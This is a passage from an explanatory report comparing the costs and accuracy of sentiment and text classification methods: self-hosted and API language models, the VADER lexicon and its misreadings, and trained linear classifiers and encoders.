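These results depend heavily on the assumptions, two of which favor running the model yourself. The results assume a job that writes twice as much as it reads, which few jobs do, and output is the expensive part of a bill. They also compare self-hosting with GPT-5, though a buyer happy with gpt-oss-120b could buy that model from a host. The assumed speed of 220 tokens a second, however, makes self-hosting look more expensive, because it is very slow for two A100s serving many requests. Ornn's full-use cost of $0.12 per million tokens, at a rent of about $1.35 an hour, implies about 3,100 tokens a second per chip.

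The next table repeats the gpt-oss-120b case with the hosted price from May 2026 and the current price of GPT-6 Luna. It keeps the paper's hardware price, electricity rate and share of output, and varies the speed and the hours.

| Tokens per second | Hours per month | Tokens per month | Payback against a host | Payback against GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 176 | 139 million | never | 83 years |
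| 220 | 730 | 578 million | never | 20 years |
| 6,250 | 176 | 4.0 billion | 4.9 years | 21 months |
| 6,250 | 730 | 16.4 billion | 14 months | 5 months |

At the paper's speed and hours of use, the hardware never pays for itself, because the electricity alone costs $21 a month and a host would charge about $18.50 for the same tokens. At the higher speed, running around the clock, the hardware pays for itself in just over a year, but only if the buyer needs 16 billion tokens a month.

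Long payback times are also correct only if the host's price stays the same. In the 4.9-year case, the host's bill starts at about $527 a month. If the host's price fell by 40% a year, all future bills would total about $12,000, so the $30,000 of hardware would never pay for itself.

### Power, space and staff

Electricity for the chips is usually a small part of the cost, but a large server also needs cooling, a network connection and space. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, estimated that owning a server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $23,000 a month. The server itself costs $550,000, or about $17,000 a month with a three-year loan at 8%. Space in a data centre adds $3,750, power $700 and bandwidth $600, and smaller items make up the rest. Wickham, a data scientist, worked out the costs with Claude's help and calls the analysis crude.

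He assumed 48,000 tokens a second and 75% utilisation, which gives a cost of $0.25 per million tokens. Several hosts charged the equivalent of $1.13 for the same mix of agent work, and the cheapest charged $0.59. If his other assumptions hold, the server would become cheaper than the hosts charging $1.13 at 16% utilisation, and cheaper than the cheapest host at 31%.

When aistack ran Kimi K3 on eight similar chips, though, the server generated only 122 tokens a second across 16 coding sessions. At Wickham's ratio of 20 input tokens to each output token, that is about 2,600 total tokens a second, which would cost around $3.50 per million even at full use. A higher ratio of input to output would narrow the gap. Still, changing only the assumed speed can make the server much cheaper or much more expensive than a host.

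Wickham's running costs also change aistack's result for GLM-5.2. The ownership cost in aistack's calculation implies a server price of about $360,000, or $6,000 a month over five years. Adding $5,050 a month for space, power and bandwidth raises the required utilisation from 15% to 28%. Adding half the time of an engineer who costs $180,000 a year raises it further to 46%, well above what aistack considers normal for a well-run system.

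Staff costs matter most for small organisations. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a start-up that spent $325 a month on commercial AI. A local model replaced $88 to $117 of that and cost $10 to $30 a month to run, saving $58 to $107 a month. An hour or two of an engineer's time each month would cancel the saving, and the team found that routing work to the local machine was harder than expected and took attention away from commercial work. Engineers at the cloud provider cloudscale.ch (2026) also had to tune the model, the serving software and the coding agent before the system performed well.

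Staff costs matter much less at very high volume. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a closed model's API and $200,000 on the company's own hardware. The lower figure leaves out engineers and the cost of developing the model, but the salaries of several engineers would not close a gap that large. However, if a small-tier API model at a twentieth of the price were good enough, the API bill would be $300,000, and one engineer could cost more than the $100,000 saved by running the model in-house.

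### Models on a personal computer

Running a model on a computer you already own adds no purchase cost. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured electricity costs of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens for short requests on recent Nvidia graphics cards, which works out to between 16 and 78 cents for a million reviews. At 30 million tokens a day, which the paper treats as typical of a small team, the job would take about five days.

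The cost rises with prompt length, reaching $0.14 per million tokens with 32,000 tokens of context, which is more than the input price of GPT-6 Luna.

Buying a graphics card to run a model makes sense only with heavy use. In one of the paper's comparisons, an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card, takes 8,772 days (about 24 years) to pay for itself at a million tokens a day. At 30 million a day, it takes about 292 days. Spreading a $2,000 purchase price over two years adds $2.74 to the cost of each million tokens at the lower volume, many times the price of a small-tier model. If the card costs $4,000, both the payback time and the added cost double.

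This is also a problem for Pan and colleagues' advice to small firms. They recommend such a card to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and say it will pay for itself in 0.3 to 3 months, but that calculation assumes roughly 95 to 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, a card running their best small model would take about 29 months to pay for itself compared with using GPT-5. The same tokens cost $3.67 a month on GPT-6 Luna, so compared with that model the card would take more than 45 years, even with free electricity.

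Models that fit on a personal computer are less capable than the best ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models for a consumer GPU trailed the best models overall by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU. The difference can be large on harder work. Qwen3.6, which fits on a desktop machine, solved 37% of aistack's coding tasks, while Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%.

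Speed is the other limit. With a single user, Qwen3.6 on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, took almost three times as long as Claude Code, and the machine could not handle more than one or two sessions at once. An H200 running the same model produced at least 30 times as many tokens. Neither limit matters much for sorting reviews, where a model at the level of GPT-3.5 may be good enough and the results can wait until morning.

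### A large labelling job

Self-hosting is cheapest when someone rents a machine to process a large batch of texts, runs it at full capacity and switches it off when the job is done. The queue of texts keeps utilisation close to 100%, and because no one needs any particular answer immediately, the machine can process hundreds of texts together. Costs are also lower because the job is mostly processing input rather than generating text, and the software can cache the instructions shared by every prompt.

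A million reviews contain 155 million tokens. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for gpt-oss-120b, one B200 would process them in 58 minutes, which costs $9.22 at the late-November rent. Cerebrium's *LLM Inference Cost at Scale* describes a setup that is slower per GPU, in which 42 H100s running the same model process 12 million tokens a minute at $2.44 a minute. They would finish the reviews in 13 minutes, for about $31.50. Both setups cost more than the $6.75 that a host would have charged in May, even assuming the machines are never idle.

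A smaller model can cost less than that. An H100 can perform at most about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and processing one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion. If the software achieves 40% of the maximum, the chip processes roughly 50,000 tokens a second. At that speed, processing the reviews takes about 52 minutes and costs $2.54 at $2.95 an hour. This is an estimate, and a trial run on a few thousand reviews would show the real speed.

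Running an open model yourself saves about $15 per million reviews compared with GPT-6 Luna. If setup takes an engineer two days at $100 an hour, you recover that cost after about 107 million reviews, or about 260 million compared with the half-price batch rate on Claude Haiku 5.5. A host that offers a similarly small model may be cheaper than either, without any setup.

### When the text cannot leave the building

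Some organisations can't send their text to a model provider at any price. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, says that sending data to an outside API is often not an option in health care, law and finance. Falconer works for Confluent, which sells data software, but the restriction is real for any organisation whose contracts or regulators forbid sharing the data. For these organisations, the price per token matters only when choosing among the methods they are allowed to use.

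The cost depends heavily on exactly what a company's data rules forbid. A company that objects only to a particular developer, or to the country where that developer operates, can buy access to the same open model from a different host. If the rules allow rented machines under the company's control, it can run the model in its own cloud account. If the text has to stay on the premises, the company needs its own hardware.

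A clinic might want to sort 10,000 patient messages a month, each as long as a review. GPT-6 Luna would do it for about 18 cents. Renting an H100 all month would cost about $2,150, but the clinic could collect the messages and rent the chip for one hour, for $2.95. If the messages can't leave the building, a small model on a computer the clinic already owns could process them for less than a cent of electricity. Keeping the messages private is expensive mainly when the clinic needs answers immediately at any time of day, because it then has to keep a machine running for messages that take only seconds to process.

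## What does a sentiment lexicon cost, and what does it get wrong?

A lexicon method sorts text without a language model. It scores the text from a fixed list of word values and runs very quickly on an ordinary computer. Its weakness is accuracy, which depends heavily on the kind of text. One lexicon method came closer to the average judgement of twenty readers on tweets than a single reader did, but another did no better than chance on business support tickets.

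### How VADER scores a text

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed VADER, one of the most widely used lexicon methods, with social media in mind. To build its word list, they collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations and paid online workers to rate them from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings per entry. They kept about 7,500 entries that had a non-zero average and broad agreement among raters. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

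The rules came from a close reading of 800 strongly worded tweets. To decide how much each rule should change a score, Hutto and Gilbert wrote variations of 30 tweets and asked workers to rate those too. An exclamation mark made the average rating about 0.29 points stronger, and capitals 0.73 points.

Many people run VADER through the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a free package for the programming language Python. The program published by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, works roughly like this:

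1. Split the text at the spaces, strip the punctuation from around each word and discard single characters.
2. Look up each word. A word that isn't in the list counts as 0.
3. If a word is in capitals and some of the others are not, move its value 0.733 further from zero.
4. Check the three words before it. An intensifier such as "very" moves the value up to 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" moves it the same distance closer. A negation such as "not" multiplies the value by −0.74.
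5. If the text contains "but", halve the values before it and multiply the values after it by 1.5.
6. Add up the values. Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero, and repeated question marks have a similar effect.
7. Turn the total x into a score between −1 and 1 with the formula x / √(x² + 15).

For the single word "good", x is 1.9, so the score is 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) = 0.44. For "not good", x is 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.406, and the score is −0.34. Users normally treat scores of 0.05 or more as positive, scores of −0.05 or less as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

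| Text | Total (x) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| very good | 2.193 | 0.49 |
| The food is GOOD | 2.633 | 0.56 |
| good!!! | 2.776 | 0.58 |
| not good | −1.406 | −0.34 |
| not very good | −1.623 | −0.39 |
| The food here is great, but the service is horrible | −2.2 | −0.49 |

Most of these scores are sensible. The exception is "not very good", which most people would probably read as milder than "not good". VADER scores it as more negative because it strengthens "good" before reversing it.

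The final formula also compresses large totals. A text with ten unmodified uses of "good" scores 0.98, and more praise can barely raise it. Long texts therefore tend to score close to −1 or 1, so scoring them sentence by sentence is better.

### Sentences that VADER misreads

Since the rules are public, anyone can work out in advance which sentences will cause trouble. All of these come out clearly positive:

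| Text | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Great, the battery lasted a whole hour | 0.62 | Sarcasm |
| Police found the bomb | 0.61 | The code lists "the bomb" as slang for something excellent |
| The food here isn't really all that great | 0.66 | "Isn't" is four words before "great" |
| The food was good. The service was not good. | 0.70 | A bug in how the code handles repeated words |

The sentence about food that "isn't really all that great" is Hutto and Gilbert's example of negation. They found that checking the three preceding words catches nearly 90% of cases where a negation reverses the meaning, but this check misses their example. Checking more words would catch it, but might also apply negations to words they don't belong to.

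The bug affects any word that appears twice. The code finds the position of the word's first appearance both times, so it treats the second "good" as if no "not" came before it. If the customer writes the same two sentences in the opposite order, the score drops from 0.70 to −0.59. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results gives 0.05 in either order.

Sarcasm is much harder to fix, because the words themselves are positive and the reader has to know that an hour is a poor battery life. Specialised communities cause a similar problem. In *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, Kilian and Kleffmann (2026) studied WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where amateur investors discuss shares, and warned a language model in its instructions that profanity and insults there often express enthusiasm for a stock. A language model can take this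 one-sentence warning into account, whereas a lexicon user would have to find the affected words and change their values. Even that would fail for words that the forum uses both positively and negatively.

### The running cost

The best published indication of VADER's speed is rather vague. Hutto and Gilbert report that a laptop with a 3 GHz processor analysed a set of texts in "a fraction of a second". If their smallest test set, which had 3,708 sentences, took a full second, VADER processed about 3,700 sentences a second.

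At that speed, VADER would process a million five-sentence reviews in about 22 minutes. Assuming a processor core rents for five cents an hour, the job would cost about two cents. The same job would cost $17.50 with GPT-6 Luna, roughly 900 times as much. Even at a tenth of the speed, VADER would cost only about 20 cents.

Old versions of vaderSentiment may be much slower on long texts. According to its *Features and Updates* documentation, running time once grew with roughly the fourth power of a text's length, so a text twice as long would take about 16 times as long to score. After a rewrite, running time grows in proportion to length.

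Staff time costs far more than processor time. At $100 an hour, one hour of an engineer's time costs as much as running VADER on about five billion reviews. For nearly any real job, the work of setting up and checking the method, and any harm from its mistakes, matter more than the computing costs.

### Agreement with human readers

Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on 4,200 tweets, using the average rating of 20 people as the correct answer. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. VADER scored 0.96, while individual human raters scored 0.84.

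This is less surprising than it sounds, because averaging smooths out each rater's quirks, and VADER's word values are themselves averages of ratings from the same kind of online worker. The test also favoured VADER because Hutto and Gilbert had written 200 of the tweets to try out their rules, and these appear to be the same 200 that they used to set the size of each adjustment. They mention that other methods of the time typically got about 60% of social media texts right when there was a neutral category, so 0.96 was far above the usual range.

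Accuracy was much lower in later tests on other text. Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, took 200 posts from each of two British online communities for people with lung conditions. Five experts labelled every post as positive, negative or neutral, and the majority label counted as correct. VADER was the most accurate of three lexicon methods on the asthma community's posts, but the published figures imply that it labelled only 120 of the 200 correctly. The best OpenAI model in the main comparison, o3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, labelled 174 correctly.

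| | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Matches the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 105 | 54 | 41 | – |
| VADER | 116 | 62 | 22 | 60% |
| o3 with examples | 110 | 59 | 31 | 87% |

The language models had an advantage because their prompts included the experts' rules for difficult cases, which VADER can't use. Even the two experts who agreed most gave the same label to only 82% of the posts, so some of VADER's 80 errors are on posts where a sensible person might have chosen the same label as VADER. That disagreement can't explain the whole gap, since the language models labeled the same posts.

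These models were from 2025, and the cheaper "mini" versions also got at least 82% right. A current small-tier model would probably do about as well on posts like these, although the study can't confirm that.

### Support tickets

Business customers tend to write politely even when they are unhappy, which makes their unhappiness hard for any method to detect. Vidigal (2026), in *From TextBlob to LLM Agents*, tested 17 approaches at Yugabyte, a database company that asks customers to rate its support once a ticket is closed. Over five years, customers rated 533 tickets and gave only 26 a bad rating.

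Because so few ratings were bad, a program that labelled every customer satisfied would be right 95% of the time without finding a single unhappy one. Vidigal therefore used the Matthews correlation instead of accuracy. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, however rare one class is.

TextBlob, the lexicon method that Yugabyte used in 2022, had a correlation of −0.012, which is no better than guessing. Vidigal scored TextBlob on single comments and the language models on whole tickets, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The study also gives two figures for the share of unhappy customers that TextBlob found, 52% in one table and about zero in another. TextBlob still seems no better than guessing, because even 52% is about what a method would find by flagging half of all comments at random.

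Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a correlation of 0.347 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.47). It flagged 71 tickets and found 17 of the 26 unhappy customers, so about three of every four alerts were false alarms. Yugabyte accepts this because a support engineer can dismiss a false alarm in under a minute, while losing a large customer is very expensive.

Vidigal estimates the cost at $0.60 per thousand tickets, based on published prices and assumed token counts. Vidigal also mentions a bill of about $15 a month for fewer than 300 tickets, which would cost less than 20 cents at the estimated rate. The system may reread tickets as new comments arrive, or the bill may include other services. The estimates for the Claude models are consistent with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per ticket. At that size, a thousand tickets would cost $0.45 on GPT-6 Luna.

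Language models did not always give useful results. Vidigal tested twelve with the same instructions, and for five of them the interval around the correlation included zero. An earlier system at Yugabyte used a language model to judge sentiment while filling in more than 20 other fields, and it found none of the unhappy customers.

### Information that isn't in the text

All twelve language models missed the same five unhappy customers, about a fifth of the total. Fewer than 30% of the models caught each of another five, which brings the hard-to-find customers to ten, or 38% of the total. One customer whom every model missed had written a neutral request, "Please provide a license for YugabyteDB", and then waited two weeks for the license. The company could have found this customer without text analysis by checking how long each ticket stayed open.

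The same problem limits attempts to predict share prices from online discussion. Kilian and Kleffmann scored 623,360 Reddit posts and comments about GameStop, AMC and Nokia from November 2020 to May 2022 with both VADER and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They then tested whether each day's average score could predict a rise in the share price the next day. They measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a day before a rise scores higher than a day before a fall, so guessing gives 0.5.

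VADER's results ranged from 0.48 to 0.57, and the language model's average scores for how strongly people favoured a stock ranged from 0.46 to 0.52. A composite index that also used the model's ratings for sarcasm and relevance reached at most 0.53. For AMC, that index had a statistically significant link to the size of the next day's return, but the researchers tried many combinations and didn't correct for that.

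Nobody labelled the posts by hand, so this study can't show which method classified their sentiment more accurately. The language model may well have interpreted the slang correctly and still failed to predict the price because the posts held no useful information about it. If each post took 100 input tokens and 25 output tokens, repeating the job on GPT-6 Luna would cost about $14, compared with a cent or two for VADER. That is a small sum, but in this study the language model was no better than VADER at predicting whether the price would rise.

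### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Many users don't need to know what any particular text says. A shop may only want to know whether its reviews are getting better or worse, and an average over thousands of texts can be accurate even when many individual scores are wrong.

Averaging many reviews reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose VADER's score for a typical review is off by 0.5, and the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The error in an average of n reviews is then about 0.5 / √n, or 0.005 for 10,000 reviews. If VADER also adds 0.1 to every score, the average will be about 0.1 too high no matter how many reviews are averaged.

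VADER mislabelled 80 of the 200 asthma posts, but the errors largely cancelled out. It found 54 more positive posts than negative ones, and the experts found 51 more. It did much worse on the neutral posts, giving 33 of the 41 a positive or negative label, and its total count of neutral posts was about half the right number.

Even errors that favour neither side can distort a percentage. If a method labels 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative reviews as positive, then

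measured share = 0.8 × true share + 0.2 × (1 − true share)

When half the reviews are positive, the method reports 50%. If the true share rises to 70%, it reports only 62%, so a 20-point improvement looks like 12 points. The direction is right, and the shop can correct the size if it has labelled a sample of reviews to measure the error rates.

The correction no longer works if the error rates change or differ between the groups being compared. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, found such a difference in 1.7 million posts on TalkLife, a site where people tag their own posts with a mood. They compared these tags with the output of three lexicon methods, including VADER, and of small neural networks and open-weight language models. All these types of method generally made more errors on men's posts, for both positive and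 negative moods.

Suppose a method detects 60% of sad posts by women and 54% of sad posts by men. If both groups are equally sad, the women will appear to write 11% more sad posts (0.60 / 0.54 = 1.11). Smirnov and colleagues calculate that the difference in error rates alone could create a gap of more than 10% between groups in 48% of the combinations of method and mood they tested. Collecting more posts would make the false gap look more certain, and switching to a language model wouldn't remove it.

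A lexicon can also make errors that depend on the subject of the text. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, analysed 85 interviews with four public commentators, including the investor Ray Dalio, to see whether they sounded more certain when they were pessimistic. Chen first counted negative words and words of certainty, such as "absolutely" and "never". In Dalio's interviews, the two monthly measures rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.85, and the other three speakers showed the same pattern. When a language model labelled the sentences instead, Dalio's correlation fell to 0.21, and none of the four speakers' correlations was statistically significant.

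The fall from 0.85 to 0.21 probably exaggerates the fault in the word list. As printed, Chen's formula multiplies each month's rate of keywords by the number of interviews in that month. A month with five interviews would score five times as high in every category as a month with one, even if the speaker talked the same way, so any two categories would appear to rise and fall together. Words of doubt such as "maybe" correlated with negative words about as strongly as words of certainty did, which is what this mistake would produce.

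Chen's comparison of individual sentences doesn't depend on that formula. The word list marked 547 of Dalio's sentences as certain, but the language model labeled 223 of those (41%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. In one of them, Dalio described himself as "never absolutely totally confident", and the list counted both "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. There were no human labels, so the language model may be wrong about some of the 223, but the list is clearly wrong about that one. Chen argues that such phrases are more common when Dalio is talking about gloomy subjects. If so, the list's errors would be concentrated in the negative months and create a false pattern.

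A lexicon's errors on one product are probably similar each month, so they matter less when a shop tracks that product's score over time than when it compares different products or groups of customers. Favourable reviews of a horror film, unlike those of a kettle, will include words such as "terrifying" that a lexicon counts as negative.

### Reasons to use a fixed word list anyway

van der Veen and Bleich (2024), in *The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning*, accept that lexicons may be somewhat less accurate than the alternatives, but argue that they have other strengths. Their own method, MultiLexScaled, averages the scores from several general-purpose word lists. If one list has a strange value for a word, the others will dilute it. Averaging can't help with mistakes that all the lists share, though, such as taking sarcasm literally.

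One strength of sentiment lexicons is that they can give graded scores. VADER scores "okay" at 0.23 and "great" at 0.62, while a positive label treats them as the same. If newspaper coverage of a group went from mildly to harshly negative, a count of negative articles would show no change. Van der Veen and Bleich found that labelling texts only as positive or negative led to wrong conclusions about how British newspapers' coverage of Muslims changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about how broadsheets differed from tabloids. Language models can also produce graded scores, as Kilian and Kleffmann's did on a scale from −1 to 1, so this is mainly an argument against two-way labels.

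Reproducibility is a stronger reason to use a lexicon. The same version of VADER gives the same text the same score on any computer, and a researcher can keep a copy indefinitely. A provider can withdraw a closed language model, after which nobody can repeat the analysis exactly. Downloading an open-weight model avoids that problem.

A lexicon user still has to record the software version. The code in *Natural Language Toolkit* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues, 2021) recognises "but" and "BUT" but misses "But" at the start of a sentence. The current code does recognise it. The review "The food was great. But the service was horrible." therefore scores 0.15 in the older version and −0.49 in the newer one. Researchers who used both versions without noticing could mistake the effect of the update for a change in customers' opinions.

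A lexicon's scores are also easy to explain. Every score comes from a short list of words and rules, so a user can see which word caused a mistake and change its value. Chen traced the errors on Dalio's sentences by looking at the words that had matched. A language model can generate a reason for its label, but that reason may not describe how the model produced the label.

VADER's word list and rules are for English. According to the copy of the project's description on ecosyste.ms, other languages appear only in a demonstration that needs an internet connection, presumably to translate the text first. An equivalent for another language would need new ratings and rewritten rules for negation and emphasis. Hutto and Gilbert paid workers 25 cents for every 25 ratings, plus another 25 cents for good work, so their 90,000 ratings probably cost up to about $1,800. At list price, GPT-6 Luna could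 sort about 100 million short English reviews for that amount, and somewhat fewer in languages whose words break into more tokens.

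## What do small trained classifiers cost, and how accurate are they?

A trained classifier learns which words matter from texts its user has labelled. It can learn that "terrifying" is praise in a review of a horror film, which a general-purpose lexicon can't. Running one on a busy machine costs between a cent and a few dollars per million short texts. The labels usually cost far more than that, and a classifier trained on too few of them can be much less accurate than a cheap language model.

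### How a linear classifier learns

Logistic regression, the most common linear classifier, adds up a weight for each word in a text, adds a constant, and turns the total z into a probability:

probability that the text is positive = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Suppose that partway through training the constant is 0.3, "great" has a weight of 2.0, "broke" has −2.2 and all other words are still at zero. The review "Great kettle but it broke" gets a total of 0.1 and a probability of about 0.52. A person labelled this review negative, so the probability should be 0. The program therefore lowers the weight of every word in the review by a small fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth, "great" drops to 1.95, "broke" to −2.25 and "kettle" to −0.05. Training on favourable reviews that mention kettles raises that weight again, so after many passes through the examples "kettle" ends near zero and "broke"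 strongly negative.

Most users replace the raw word counts with TF-IDF, which multiplies each count by a number that is larger for rarer words. In its simplest form, that number is the natural logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. In a set of 1,000 reviews, a word that appears in 500 gets 0.7 and a word that appears in one gets 6.9. TF-IDF ignores word order (*Forgotten Words*, 2026), so users often also count pairs of adjacent words, which gives "not good" its own weight.

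Two other linear methods appear in the studies below. Naive Bayes calculates its weights directly from how often each word occurs in each category, instead of adjusting them gradually. A support vector machine uses the weights that leave the widest possible gap between the categories.

### How a fine-tuned encoder differs

An encoder is a neural network that processes each word using the words on both sides of it. Its developer first trains it on a large amount of ordinary text. For BERT, Google hid 15% of the words and trained the network to predict them. The user then adds a final layer with one output per category and trains the whole network further on labelled examples.

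Encoders are built much like large language models but are far cheaper to run. DistilBERT, a popular encoder, has 66 million parameters, about a 120th as many as the small 8-billion-parameter language model in the earlier examples. An encoder needs no instructions, because it has already learned the task from labelled examples, and it produces its probabilities in one pass without writing tokens.

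### Labelling

If a person takes 30 seconds to label a text and earns $20 an hour, each label costs about 17 cents. At that rate, 1,000 labels cost $167 and 10,000 cost $1,667. Having a second person check every label doubles the cost.

Some projects use very few labelled examples. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), a study of hosting services advertised on Telegram, labelled 261 messages, trained a logistic regression on three quarters of them and applied it to 1,116,071 messages. Having two people label the 261 messages at 30 seconds each would cost about $87. But only about 65 messages were left for testing, so a measured accuracy of 80% could easily be off by 10 points.

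The number of labels needed depends heavily on the task. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared Naive Bayes, trained on up to about 10,000 examples, with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model given instructions but no examples. With about 10,000 labels, Naive Bayes matched the language model at sorting messages into 20 newsgroups and came close on news topics, but it did not catch up on Amazon reviews. On the news and the reviews, DistilBERT overtook Naive Bayes at about 250 labels.

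Anyone who uses a language model should also label a few hundred texts to test it, so only part of the labelling cost is extra for a trained classifier. Some labels are free. For example, a shop whose customers leave star ratings can train a classifier on those reviews and then apply it to emails or social media posts, which have no ratings, although it should check that the classifier still works on them. A language model can also produce the labels, though some will be wrong.

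### Training and retraining

Training a linear classifier costs almost nothing. In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025), logistic regression took 1.7 seconds to train and test on 10,662 sentences from film reviews, while RoBERTa, an encoder, took just over five minutes on the same desktop machine.

Fine-tuning an encoder costs a few dollars. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), fine-tuning with 500 labelled examples per task took a median of 0.37 GPU-hours, or about $1.10 at the late-November rental price of an H100. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) trained an encoder on 170,623 descriptions of terrorist attacks in about four hours on one A100, at an estimated cost of $5 to $15.

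A classifier can be less accurate on texts that differ from its training data. *Baszta* (2026) describes a classifier that detects unsafe content in Polish. On texts similar to the training data, a logistic regression had an average F1 score of 0.868 across categories, close to the fine-tuned encoder's 0.911. On a different Polish test set, the logistic regression's score fell to 0.462 and the encoder's to 0.496.

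Categories can also become more or less common over time. In Meher's data, coders marked the type of attack as unknown in 3.8% of the incidents before 2017 and 11.5% of those from 2017 on. A classifier trained on the earlier incidents would predict far too few attacks of unknown type in the later ones.

The main cost of retraining is therefore the new labels. Labelling 500 new texts every quarter would cost about $333 a year, plus a few dollars for computing. Those labels would also show whether accuracy had dropped, so someone using a language model instead might want to buy some too.

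### Running cost

Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, timed a logistic regression on a laptop at 0.8 milliseconds per message. At that speed, a million messages take about 13 minutes. If a processor core costs five cents an hour, classifying them costs about one cent, roughly what VADER costs.

An encoder runs best on a GPU. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used DistilRoBERTa, a small encoder, to label the emotions in about 2.4 million comments from a social network for AI agents. The job took about 35 minutes on four RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards from 2020. That is 2.3 GPU-hours, or just under one GPU-hour per million comments. An A100 is faster than an RTX 3090 and rents for about $1.35 an hour, so labeling a million of these comments on an A100 would cost at most about $1.30. The median comment had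 50 tokens, and longer texts would cost more.

Sada and colleagues measured DistilBERT on the same type of card at 1,678 texts a second, almost six times as fast. They split the texts into tokens before timing the model, while Dube and colleagues' time probably includes that step. Two other studies used ModernBERT, a newer and larger encoder. Meher ran the smaller version on a MacBook and classified 37,709 texts in 5.5 minutes, and *WildSEEK* (2026) reports 11 seconds per 1,000 predictions with the large version.

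| Method | Texts per second | Time for a million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, laptop | 1,250 | 13 minutes | $0.01 |
| DistilBERT, one RTX 3090 | 1,678 | 10 minutes | $0.22 |
| DistilRoBERTa, one RTX 3090 | 288 | 58 minutes | $1.30 |
| ModernBERT-base, MacBook | 114 | 2.4 hours | electricity only |
| ModernBERT-large | 91 | 3.1 hours | about $4 |

The GPU rows use the A100 rental price, and the last row assumes the machine was a GPU that rented for the same price. The texts also differ in length, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

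The speed gap between linear classifiers and encoders is larger on an ordinary processor. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that an encoder with 421 million parameters was 54 times slower than a TF-IDF classifier, even after compression.

Extra questions to an encoder can add very little computing time, unlike separate calls to a language model. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), one RoBERTa model that scored all the emotions at once took 1.08 milliseconds per sentence, while using a separate model for each emotion took 9.74 milliseconds in total.

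### Accuracy on 22 datasets

Cunha and colleagues compared twelve methods on 22 sets of labelled texts. Three were traditional methods, including logistic regression and a support vector machine, and four were small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The other five were open-weight language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which have since been superseded. They fine-tuned these larger models on the same labels as the other methods, so the results don't show how well a language model classifies texts from instructions alone.

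The table gives the average F1 score for one method of each type, with every category counting equally.

| Texts | Support vector machine | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 topic datasets | 73.5 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| 8 sentiment datasets | 76.0 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| 3 very large datasets | 76.3 | 80.1 | 83.6 |

Across all 22, Llama beat the support vector machine by an average of 11 points and RoBERTa by 3. Cunha and colleagues put the gains at about 7 and 2 points, which seems low given the scores they report.

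The averages combine short and long texts, but RoBERTa's lead over logistic regression was much larger on short ones. On single sentences from film reviews, logistic regression scored 75.7 and RoBERTa 89.0. On Yelp reviews, which average 132 words, they scored 94.9 and 97.9, although the set had only 5,000 reviews. A longer review usually contains several words that show the reviewer's opinion, so a linear classifier, which adds up word weights, can misjudge one and still classify the review correctly. A linear classifier may therefore be enough for a shop with full-length reviews.

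The language models were on average 590 times slower to train and test than the traditional methods. On MEDLINE, a set of 860,424 texts, the support vector machine took 44 minutes, RoBERTa 16 hours and Llama four days.

### Encoders against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two language models received instructions and, in some runs, a few examples. The encoders ran on rented machines without GPUs and handled one request at a time. Valdes Gonzalez concludes that, at January 2026 prices, the encoders cost roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much as the language models.

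Both language models are now out of date, and GPT-4o cost 25 times as much per input token as GPT-6 Luna does. The last column below shows what Luna would cost if it used as many tokens as GPT-4o did without examples. Costs are per million texts.

| Dataset | Best encoder, F1 | Best language model, F1 | Best encoder, cost | GPT-4o, cost | GPT-6 Luna, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.8 | 96.5 | $32.98 | $842.78 | $33.81 |
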